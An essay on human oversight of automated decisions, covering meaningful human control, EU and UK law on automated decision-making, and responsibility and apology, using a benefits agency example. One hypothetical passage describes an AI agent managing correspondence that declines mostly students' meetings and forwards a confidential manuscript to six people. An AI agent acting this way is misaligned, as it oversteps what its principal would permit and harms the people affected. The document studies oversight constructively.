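A senior banker's written statement of responsibilities sets out in advance what that person has to know and be able to stop. Defenders of human oversight want something similar for automated decisions in general. In the strongest version of their argument, blame requires control and knowledge, and organisations can arrange for somebody to have both. This doesn't depend on people being better judges than machines. If nobody at the benefits agency understood the matching program or could stop it, that was a result of how the agency hired and trained staff and bought software, and it could have done these things differently.

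### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this idea into a theory of meaningful human control. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary responsibility. In that account, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces may see that he ought to go outside to help someone but be unable to, so his way of deciding doesn't respond enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a way of deciding that isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the same two conditions to systems made up of people and machines.

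Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the facts they depend on, had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky standing in snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

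The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly react to them, for instance with anger, because of what the system does.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision, so the theory can apply to a program that handles a million records. The person who meets the tracing condition may be a designer, and the system may track a legislator's reasons. Human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. He is plainly guilty because the weapon is under his control.

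### The agency without control, and with it

The agency's original arrangement fails both conditions. The agency's reason for sending a notice is that the person owes money, but the program responds to a matching name and date of birth, which nearly always belong to one person. The woman owed nothing, and the notice went out anyway. The reviewer made no difference because he saw the same merged record and had under five minutes to look at it.

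Tracing fails if the necessary understanding is split between people. Suppose the programmer knows strangers can share a name and birth date, but assumes reviewers will catch such cases. The manager knows people will hold him to account for false notices, but believes the supplier's assurance that there will be hardly any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who know they will answer for it, and call this a responsibility gap. That seems too generous to the manager, because their wording requires only that someone be in a position to understand, and he could have asked for a trial run.

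Suppose the agency does run a trial and finds that 800 of the 1,000 wrong notices come from 2,000 flagged records that lack an identifying number. The manager sends only those 2,000 to the reviewers. In the same twenty working days, they can spend 48 minutes on each file, which is enough to telephone the person or request the missing form. Even if they catch all 800 mistakes, 200 of the other 18,000 notices will still be wrong, or about 1.1 per cent, compared with five per cent of the original 20,000. The manager knows this figure, signs the order to go ahead and puts his name on the letters, along with the phone number of a team that can cancel a debt. A clerk left the identifying number off the woman's form, so a reviewer would ring her and cancel the notice.

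Here the system, including its reviewers, tracks the right reason in her case, and the manager meets the tracing condition. The manager knew that 200 people would still receive false notices, accepted that number, and has to justify it. But the theory only requires the system to respond to relevant reasons well enough, and it doesn't settle whether 1.1 per cent is good enough.

Whose reasons a system should track is also disputed. A manager may actually be moved by a recovery target, and a program could follow that target perfectly while ignoring the reasons that ought to move him. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should therefore concern reasons that really count in favour of an action, whether or not anyone cares about them. He sees a difficulty with this, because if everybody has a reason not to bill innocent people, a system that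 responds to that reason could be anyone's. Tracking then doesn't help to identify who is responsible for the system, and only the tracing condition can.

### What the overseer needs

The philosophers' conditions apply to a whole system and do not specify what an individual reviewer needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

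Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button is broken, or if the agency sends the notices whatever he clicks. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. A reviewer who doesn't know how the matching rule works may still know enough if the screen shows him that two addresses conflict. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. An exhausted reviewer may lack it, and so may one whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues mention someone overseeing university admissions who deliberately overrides the system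 when it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person may have plenty of power and knowledge, but doesn't provide effective oversight.

Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which effective oversight requires, also make a person morally responsible. They sum this up as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." If this is right, the conditions that would have let the reviewer stop the woman's notice would also make it fair to blame him for letting it through. An organisation therefore doesn't have to choose between preventing harm and keeping people responsible. The equation also helps identify sham oversight, because a reviewer who could not have known that the record was wrong did not protect the woman and does not deserve blame for failing to. This seems to me the best argument for human oversight, but it applies only when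 the conditions hold. Experiments have to settle whether people can meet them at a hundred files a day, and the results are mixed.

Many features of the job affect whether a reviewer meets the conditions. Time pressure limits what he can find out, and his roles may conflict if his manager also judges him by how much money the team recovers. Sterz and colleagues suggest training reviewers on examples of the system's errors, selecting which outputs they should check, and showing them the machine's answer only after they have formed their own. They also warn that making reviewers accountable can backfire. If the agency requires a written report to reject a flag but only a click to approve one, the reviewer has a reason to approve doubtful cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to designing oversight jobs and proposes making the work satisfying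 enough that people identify with it. Designers can influence this more easily than they can directly influence anyone's intentions.

There is some evidence that power and knowledge also affect whether people feel responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. Their feelings were roughly accurate, since a person without a real choice does contribute less to the outcome.

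### European law

Lawmakers adopted the idea of human involvement long before philosophers had agreed on its conditions. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include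 suitable safeguards.

On the usual reading, which Rijo (2026) also gives in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a decision is "solely" automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Regulators don't accept that an organisation can avoid this label just by having a person press a button at the end of the process.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed off another way for companies to avoid responsibility for automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the data it had used and the weight it gave them as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that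 referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court's reasoning was partly about accountability. If only the lender had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court avoided this by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA. If the benefits agency bought its flags from a contractor and approved nearly all of them, the same reasoning would probably make the contractor a decision-maker. The Court didn't specify how heavily someone must rely on a score for its provider to count as one.

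In February 2025, the Court ruled on what such a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Piernot and Ana Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision often passes through several companies' models, data and software. A company's records may show what went into an AI service and what came out, but not which version of the model ran or what thresholds it used. The company with the legal duty to explain may then be unable to reconstruct the decision.

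The EU's AI Act adds duties for the people who build and run "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. They address self-control mainly by mentioning automation bias, and Article 14 does not address whether the overseer wants to do the job properly.

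These rules don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether to reclaim benefits, but the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover the agency's original matching program, but would cover a program that had learned to do the same job from old files, even if both sent the same thousand false notices.

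Article 22 may also change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed EU reforms, included a proposal to weaken it, but the digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposal.

### The United Kingdom's revised rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the old rule, an organisation needed one of the exceptions before it could let a machine make a significant decision alone. Now it generally may, provided it tells people about such decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator describing this as a move from a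 prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards." Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, which could matter to an agency that pays disability benefits.

For the first time, the legislation itself defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't say what makes involvement meaningful, except that one must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. The Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), which regulates data protection, consulted on new guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026. The draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the fullest official answer so far. The person involved should:

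- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should review every decision about an individual before the organisation applies it. The ICO gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, that counts as meaningful involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's decisions unreviewed. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

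This exclusion of designers separates British law from the theory of meaningful human control, in which a system's behaviour can trace back to its designer. I think they differ because they have different aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody to be responsible for the system, whereas the ICO wants a human being to have considered each affected person's case. The agency's improved arrangement achieves the first aim but only partly achieves the second, because the 2,000 people whose files get 48 minutes each have had meaningful involvement, while the other 18,000 have received solely automated decisions. Sending every file to a reviewer for under five minutes would look more human and might satisfy the ICO on paper, but it would probably leave more people with false debts.

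British law lets the agency avoid the worse arrangement by sending the 18,000 notices automatically, provided it tells people that a machine decided and someone with authority reconsiders when they object. But this puts the burden on the recipients. The woman would have to open the letter, recognise that it was wrong and know that she could ask for a person to reconsider it, and some of the 200 won't do all three.

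### When there is no single decision to review

All these rules assume that there is a decision for somebody to look at. With an AI agent, which pursues a goal through many steps and uses other software, there may be no such decision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum, Kiener and two colleagues imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, replies, books meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only looks at summaries, she may not notice a problem until it has done its damage.

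Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Their supervisor considers mentoring one of her main duties and would be appalled by the pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six people who each had a reason to see it, and so circulate confidential work widely.

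Baum and his colleagues describe this as a failure to track distal reasons, meaning the broad plans, values and duties behind individual actions. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, like a driver's reason to brake now. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every reason to brake or yield and still drive in a way that conflicts with the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Reviewing actions one by one suits proximal reasons, but someone has to set out the distal ones before the agent starts.

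Baum and his colleagues therefore propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person shapes the conditions under which the agent acts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, covering the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a question, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Managers already treat staff in much this way, setting goals beforehand and assessing results later. But a manager can ask employees whether they see why something matters, and can rely on their training and knowledge of the organisation. Baum and his colleagues think an AI agent offers no such assurance, so the person in charge has to write down much of what she could leave unsaid to a colleague.

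If the benefits agency used an agent to trace overpayments, contact people and arrange repayments, a manager might write an agenda for it. He could forbid the agent to write to employers, require it to send every match without an identifying number to a reviewer, and have the run halt if more than 2% of appeals succeeded. He would then have done much of what his role required, but he would still have to answer for the results. This is Kiener's strict answerability applied to the person who sets the terms.

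The proposal usefully puts human attention where it can still change a whole pattern of decisions. It protects the first people harmed by a bad agenda less well, since the manager learns from their cases. It also depends on the agent following the agenda. Baum and his colleagues accept this and want to combine three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, limits built into its software, and outside controls such as monitors that call in a human. They write that without working mechanisms, the agenda is only "articulated intent". They also discuss the danger that the agenda creates an illusion of control.

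They think anticipatory oversight arguably fits Article 14 of the AI Act, but it fits poorly with the ICO's draft guidance, under which setting up a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. In October 2026, the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents and set out its current view, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes. The ICO says organisations must consider the whole workflow, because a series of small steps can add up to a significant decision, and a single human input isn't necessarily meaningful. It also suggests registering each agent to a named owner, with a set purpose and permissions, which is close to what Baum and his colleagues propose. In the post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), one of the ICO's executive directors, promises guidance in spring 2027.

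## The case for decision-makers who can err, own the error and apologise

The ICO wants a person to consider each case, which makes most sense if people offer something besides accuracy. One suggestion is that people can be sorry for their mistakes. An official who sends the woman a false debt notice can find out what went wrong, regret it and apologise to her. The matching program can cancel the debt, but it can't regret having billed her. Some philosophers and lawyers think such differences matter enough that people should keep making certain decisions even if machines come to make them more accurately. If they are right, that supports the premise the IBM page leaves out, that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it.

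### What the ability to err is good for

People who defend human fallibility may mean that error itself has value, or only that a being who can't err can't respond properly to an error.

Error itself seems to have no value. If the agency could eliminate its false notices at no cost, nobody would suggest keeping fifty of them so that officials could apologise. Mistakes can show that a rule is bad, and people who remember their own mistakes may be gentler about other people's. But we value the learning and the gentleness, and would gladly have them without billing anyone falsely. A better version of the claim is that the freedom to choose wrongly has value, because someone who could not do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. This may be true, but the official would get that credit at the expense of the woman who was falsely billed.

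The claim about responding to error is more promising. The argument from it runs something like this.

1. Any system that decides about large numbers of people will sometimes wrong somebody.
2. Correcting the mistake is not enough. Someone should also acknowledge the wrong to the victim, accept it as their own and regret it.
3. Only a being that holds itself to standards, and minds falling short of them, can do this.
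4. Machines do not mind anything.
5. The acknowledgement has to come from whoever made the decision.
6. So machines should not make decisions that can seriously wrong people.

Machines make mistakes, so "able to err" has to mean more than getting things wrong. A slow clock shows the wrong time, but nobody thinks it has let itself down. The matching program's mistakes are like the clock's. The complaint against the program is that nothing is at stake for it when it gets a case wrong, not that it is too perfect to understand human weakness.

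Some people will reject the argument's second step, saying that the agency owes only a refund and a corrected record. Others may expect machines to change. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, accepts that AI agents pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to expect that more autonomy will make them able to reflect on themselves or recognise another person. She adds that even if they could take on moral responsibility, people would still have to ask whether to give it to something that isn't part of human relationships.

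The argument depends mainly on the premise that whoever made the decision must be the one to acknowledge the error. Moor thought that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. If the manager can apologise for what the program did, the rest of the argument shows only that the agency needs a manager able and willing to do so. A case against letting the machine decide would have to show that the manager's apology lacks something that a human decision-maker's apology would have.

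### What a full apology contains

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith analysed apologies and called the most demanding kind a categorical apology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his is the strictest account of what an apology between two people needs. Smith's *Apologies as Remedies, Apologies as Weapons* (2017) lists thirteen elements, which overlap considerably.

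In a full apology, the offender and the victim agree on a detailed record of what happened, including what the offender was thinking, if that matters. The offender accepts blame, which is different from expressing sympathy, and does it personally, because a proxy lacks the standing. He names each harm and the principle that made it wrong. Smith's counterexample is a bishop, Hubert O'Connor, who faced charges of sexual assault and apparently apologised for breaking his vow of chastity. The offender shares the principle he broke and wishes he could undo the act. He says all this to the victim, whom he treats as an equal in a moral conversation. He doesn't repeat the offence, and he makes what redress he can. He apologises mainly for the victim's sake and feels an appropriate amount of guilt and sorrow.

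Smith means this as an ideal, and he doesn't think an apology missing a few elements is worthless. He suggests that people work out which elements they care about and check whether they are getting them.

The program can supply some of them better than a person could. If it keeps good records, it can show exactly how the two files merged, while the reviewer won't remember one file out of a hundred. It can also cancel the debt, and it is easy to reform. Once the programmer makes it require an identifying number, it will never again bill someone because of a shared name and birthday, whereas an official who promises to be more careful may forget. Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) makes the same point about AI in general. Smith, though, describes reform as resisting temptations to reoffend, and the program has no such temptations.

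The program cannot accept blame or feel regret or guilt. A chatbot could write the woman a letter covering all thirteen elements, probably better than the agency would, but the "I" in it would not refer to anyone who accepted responsibility. If the manager read the letter, agreed with it and signed it, it would be his apology, and it would hardly matter who had drafted it.

The manager has the standing to accept blame for what he chose to do, but it is less clear whether he can regret it. The careful manager knew from his trial that 200 people would still receive false notices and thought the run was worth it anyway. If he still thinks so, he doesn't wish it undone. Smith distinguishes regret from sympathising with the people a decision hurt while still endorsing it, so the careful manager can't offer any of the 200 a full apology. A careless manager who never ran a trial can offer one, because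 he should have acted differently.

A caseworker who had misread the woman's date of birth could apologise for that mistake and wish it undone without reservation. This is the best support I can find for the premise that the decision-maker has to be the one who apologises. When people decide cases one at a time, someone is usually personally responsible for each mistake. A manager who approves a program with a known error rate accepts a number of mistakes in advance, and nobody personally makes the one that affects a particular household. The contrast isn't complete, since whoever hires ten caseworkers also knows that they will get some cases wrong, but a particular caseworker still makes each mistake.

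The agency can apologise too. It can pay historians or auditors to establish the facts, refund money that no official could afford to, and change its rules for everyone. Smith thinks collective apologies are especially good at bringing about such reforms. He also thinks people can inherit a duty to put right a harm they are not to blame for, because doing so may be their job. He is more suspicious of how institutions handle blame. He says leaders tend to take credit as individuals but switch to the passive voice when something has gone wrong. A letter saying that the agency regrets the error could be sincere and still protect a manager who should have run a trial.

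Institutions also have trouble establishing the standing to apologise. When Smith was writing, Canada's government was preparing an apology for having turned away the MS St. Louis in 1939 with some 900 Jewish refugees aboard, about a quarter of whom later died in death camps. Smith pointed out that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had not caused this and that those who had caused it never authorised him to speak for them. If one of those officials had said "I was wrong", it would have meant something that no successor's apology could. Many official apologies are what Smith calls value-declaring, meaning they commit the institution to a principle without accepting blame. That may be enough for victims who mainly want to know that the wrong won't be repeated.

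The motives behind an apology matter more to some victims than to others. In 2013, a leaked memo showed that British Columbia's governing Liberal party had planned apologies to Chinese and Indian voters as "quick wins". Some of the people concerned were disgusted, but others cared more about compensation than motive. The head of the Chinese Canadian National Council equated a genuine apology with one that came with substantial payment. An agency that guesses what victims want may therefore be wrong.

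### Harm that was nobody's fault

The careful manager can't wish the whole run undone, but he can still respond to the 200 people as someone who harmed them. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's lorry driver to argue that people can owe an answer without being at fault. Williams originally used the driver, in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", to illustrate a feeling he called agent-regret. Anyone who hears that the child is dead will regret it, but the driver regrets it differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab, because he did it. He may want to do something for the family, if only as a gesture. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

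Susan Wolf, in "The Moral of Moral Luck", compared two equally careless drivers, one of whom, by bad luck, kills a child. She thought they deserved the same blame. If the driver who killed the child pointed this out and carried on as the other driver did, he would be right about the blame, but there would still be something wrong with him. In her view, he lacks an unnamed virtue, a readiness to take a broad view of what one has done and to accept the consequences. She compared it to generosity, which also involves giving more than justice requires.

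David Enoch goes further and, as Gogoshin summarises him, thinks our agency has a "penumbra" of things that we do not fully control but have a duty to take responsibility for. An agency can write such a duty into a job description, which it could not do with a virtue. Mason, whom Gogoshin contrasts with Enoch, holds that taking this responsibility is voluntary and that people have reason to do it only if they value a good relationship with the person affected. On Mason's account, the manager might have no reason to take responsibility, since he will never meet the people he billed.

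The lorry driver is also a problem for the argument from fallibility, because he didn't make a mistake. We would expect the same response from a driver who never makes mistakes if the child ran out in front of him. So someone doesn't need to be able to err to respond properly. They need to be able to see what happened as their own doing and to care about it, and fallible people happen to have this ability.

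Agent-regret does not settle who should decide either. Williams limited it to a person's own past actions, or at most to actions they regard themselves as participating in. The reviewer who approved the woman's file could feel it. The manager could too, if he thinks of the run as something he did to 20,000 people, but he may equally see himself as more like a passenger in the cab. Automation leaves many people who could own the harm, but makes it easier for each of them to see it as someone else's. Whether people actually react this way is a question for experiments.

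### People who could be in your place

Sparrow, the critic of autonomous weapons, makes a more general argument in *Why machines cannot be moral*, drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. He thinks ethical dilemmas are problems for particular people, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Engineering questions are different, because two engineers with the same information should agree about whether a bridge will hold, and it doesn't matter which of them you ask. BioEdge (2025) describes Sparrow's example of a son who has to make a decision about his father. The decision would be different if the two were strangers, and a machine could imitate what the son does but never act from a son's perspective. Sparrow also argues that machines cannot feel remorse, and concludes that engineers could build at best a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

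This explains why we would be uneasy about a son who asked a program what to do and then did it, but it explains much less about a benefits agency. The woman wants the reviewer to treat her like everyone else, not to decide as somebody's son, and applying the same rule to everyone doesn't take a life history. The point about remorse applies much better to the agency, because the person she complains to will either care about what happened or not.

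Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant reach a related conclusion in "Find the Gap" (2024). They argue that the usual worries about control and knowledge are misplaced, and that the gap that matters is one of vulnerability. Evidence from cognitive science suggests that people, too, often lack insight into why they act and have less control than they suppose. We still hold one another responsible, partly because doing so helps people become more responsible. Blame seems to work between people partly because both sides have something to lose. If the woman blames the reviewer, he may feel ashamed, and if she does so unfairly, she may have to apologise. The program can upset her life but is not affected by her blame. Vallor and Vierkant describe this as an imbalance between people and sociotechnical systems, meaning machines together with the arrangements around them, and a large agency that leaves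 its phone unanswered may be hardly more vulnerable than its software.

In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a political case for human judgment. They accept that machines will increasingly outperform human experts, so their case doesn't depend on results. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of the same kind. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she could have been in the same position, which makes the verdict a form of self-government.

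Role reversal is a good ideal, but human institutions often fail it. A wealthy judge who sentences a shoplifter could in theory be tried for shoplifting, but neither of them expects it. By contrast, a reviewer on a modest salary may well have claimed benefits, or may need to after the next round of redundancies. The matching program also does rather well in one sense. If it checks everyone who has ever claimed, including the manager who approved it, he is subject to his own rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably answer that this only makes the rule reversible, while their argument concerns the act of judging. That seems right, but it means that their argument is strongest where somebody has to judge a person's conduct, and weaker where an agency is calculating a sum.

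### Correct decisions

A correct decision needs no apology, since, as *Reconciliation*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, notes, a genuine apology typically expresses the recognition that one did something wrong. An argument about responding to error therefore does not apply to the 19,000 people, of the 20,000 the program flagged, who owed the money, and it will apply to fewer people as machines improve. It also seems perverse to prefer a process that wrongs 1,000 people and apologises to them all over one that wrongs 200 and apologises to none. Most people would rather not receive a false notice than receive one followed by a sincere apology.

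Nobody can tell beforehand which decisions will turn out to be wrong, so somebody has to be ready to answer for all of them. But a manager whom people can reach by telephone can do that without making the decisions personally.

Susienka has a bolder reply. She argues that when a machine makes high-stakes decisions within existing relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant, something is lost even if human experts would always have reached the same result. She draws on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are due simply as persons. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks somebody must "bear the moral weight" by endorsing the judgment for that particular person, knowing what it will mean for their life. An official who merely reports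 the system's output hasn't done that. If every defendant went to the same unbiased program, they would all be treated alike, but no judge would have recognised any of them as a human being of equal worth.

Susienka thinks the decision-makers lose something too. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has to keep asking whether the law is good. Susienka also mentions juries that refused to convict under bad laws. If judges stop making such decisions, they may stop asking. She applies this to citizens generally, using John Dewey's idea that democracy fails when people no longer feel "effective responsibility" for their society.

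Unlike the argument from fallibility, Susienka's argument identifies a loss that better software wouldn't remove. Some of her supporting points are weaker. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but a doctor who says that an operation usually works has told the patient something about her own prospects. Susienka also requires a human being to endorse the judgment, which seems compatible with a machine having suggested it. A judge could read the program's recommendation, think hard about the defendant and adopt the sentence as her own. Susienka's answer is mostly practical. She expects that people who can override a system will rarely do so, and that the system will distance them from those affected. If these predictions about behaviour are wrong, much of her objection to human oversight fails.

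Her argument also requires that reviewers have enough time. A reviewer can't bear the moral weight of a hundred decisions a day, so keeping him in the process does very little for the people in those files. Review could do more for the 2,000 people whose files got 48 minutes each. Susienka would let the public decide which decisions deserve protection, and expects them to choose those about liberty, health and relationships, so a debt notice might not qualify. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, for instance when people have suffered biased treatment and would prefer a machine.

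Human dignity is also a theme in Catholic teaching on AI. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on capital and labour that founded modern Catholic social teaching, so he presumably sees AI as a social question on the scale of industrial work. Two Vatican offices had already written in the note *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, that only the human being, not the machine, is truly a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences. They also expressed grave concern about weapons that select targets without human intervention. In June 2024, Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His principle goes further than Sparrow's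 argument about weapons, because it would hold even if a general offered to answer for every death.

### Officials who never apologise

This may all seem a little idealised, because many officials who could apologise don't. Smith (2013) explains part of the reason in *Just Apologies*. A full apology admits guilt, which can lose a lawsuit. Some malpractice insurers will void the policy of a doctor who tells injured patients too much. Lawyers get round this by insisting that "I'm sorry" doesn't mean "I'm at fault", and some recommend such apologies as a tactic for settling disputes cheaply. Smith thinks this turns moral language into a weapon, and that an empty apology can be worse than none.

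The ability to apologise has some value even when a reviewer refuses to use it, because the woman can blame him for refusing, and she can't blame a program for that. She can also ask his manager why he refused, or go to the newspapers. But this is little consolation, and if an agency forbids its staff to admit mistakes, the possibility of an apology gives her no reason to prefer a human reviewer. She would do better with a program and a manager who writes back. Reviewers often stay silent because of lawyers and insurers, so legislators can help, and many American states now prevent courts from using certain kinds of apology as evidence.

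Gogoshin doubts that blame and apology are worth protecting, and argues that the debate about responsibility gaps takes their value for granted when we ought to ask what they are for. Their two main purposes are to make people behave better and to repair harm afterwards, and in Gogoshin's view they serve both badly. Psychological research suggests that blame can weaken people's motivation to reform. We can demand an apology but not remorse, and Gogoshin suspects that apologies often fail to satisfy the people who receive them, though studies of this don't all agree. When small children or animals do harm, we don't hold them responsible but find other ways to make peace with what happened, and we could do the same with machines.

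Gogoshin's main example of a better approach comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish or dismiss assembly workers who made mistakes, so workers hid them, small problems grew, and cars left the line with several defects. The company then stopped blaming individuals and treated each reported problem as useful information about the system. Its cars became famous for their quality. According to Waller, air traffic control made a similar change and its error rate fell dramatically.

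These cases do show that blame can be a poor way to prevent mistakes, and a benefits agency that fires reviewers for approving bad files will probably learn about fewer mistakes. But everyone on Toyota's assembly line was trying to build the same car. The woman and the agency are on opposite sides of a claim for money, and she doesn't benefit from whatever the agency learns from her case. A hospital can run a no-blame system for reporting errors among its staff and still apologise to a patient it harmed, so the example doesn't count against apologies to people outside the organisation. Gogoshin also concedes that we care that people answer for their actions, and that someone who cares why others act as they do won't accept a machine's imitation of moral reasoning.

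Gogoshin proposes control in advance in place of blame. Everyone with a legitimate stake in a system should endorse it before anyone uses it, knowing what it does, how often it fails and why it is necessary. For the matching program, this would mean telling benefit claimants that one notice in twenty would be false and asking whether they agreed. They would probably refuse, and the agency would have to improve the program before running it. If they accepted the improved version, with its 200 false notices, the agency could give those 200 people a much better answer than it can now, though some of them would still want somebody to apologise.

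## The case that less human involvement can mean better decisions

When the agency's manager sent the 2,000 doubtful files to reviewers, 800 people avoided a false debt notice. Nobody will tell them, and a debate about apologies can easily overlook them. The case for less human involvement is about people like these, who would rather avoid a false debt than receive an apology for one.

Reviewers caught those 800 mistakes, but people don't always make fewer mistakes than a program. Suppose caseworkers deciding every case by hand would bill 200 people a year who owe nothing, and a new program working alone would bill 50. If the agency keeps the caseworkers because they can feel regret, it will wrongly bill 150 more people each year. The head of the agency would have to justify this to them, and saying that a person considered their case would be a poor justification when that person got it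 wrong.

Whoever chose the program would still have to justify the 50 remaining mistakes, as Moor thought people must when they delegate a decision. The argument also depends on machines making fewer mistakes than people, and the evidence for that is much better in some fields than in others.

### Noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence that people who should reach the same judgment often don't. They called this unwanted variation noise, as distinct from bias, which pushes judgments in one direction. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is biased, while one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy. At an insurance company they studied, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent.

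Organisations rarely notice noise because they usually decide each case only once. Its errors also don't cancel out for the people affected. If one judge is too harsh to one defendant and another is too lenient to the next, both sentences are wrong even if their average is right.

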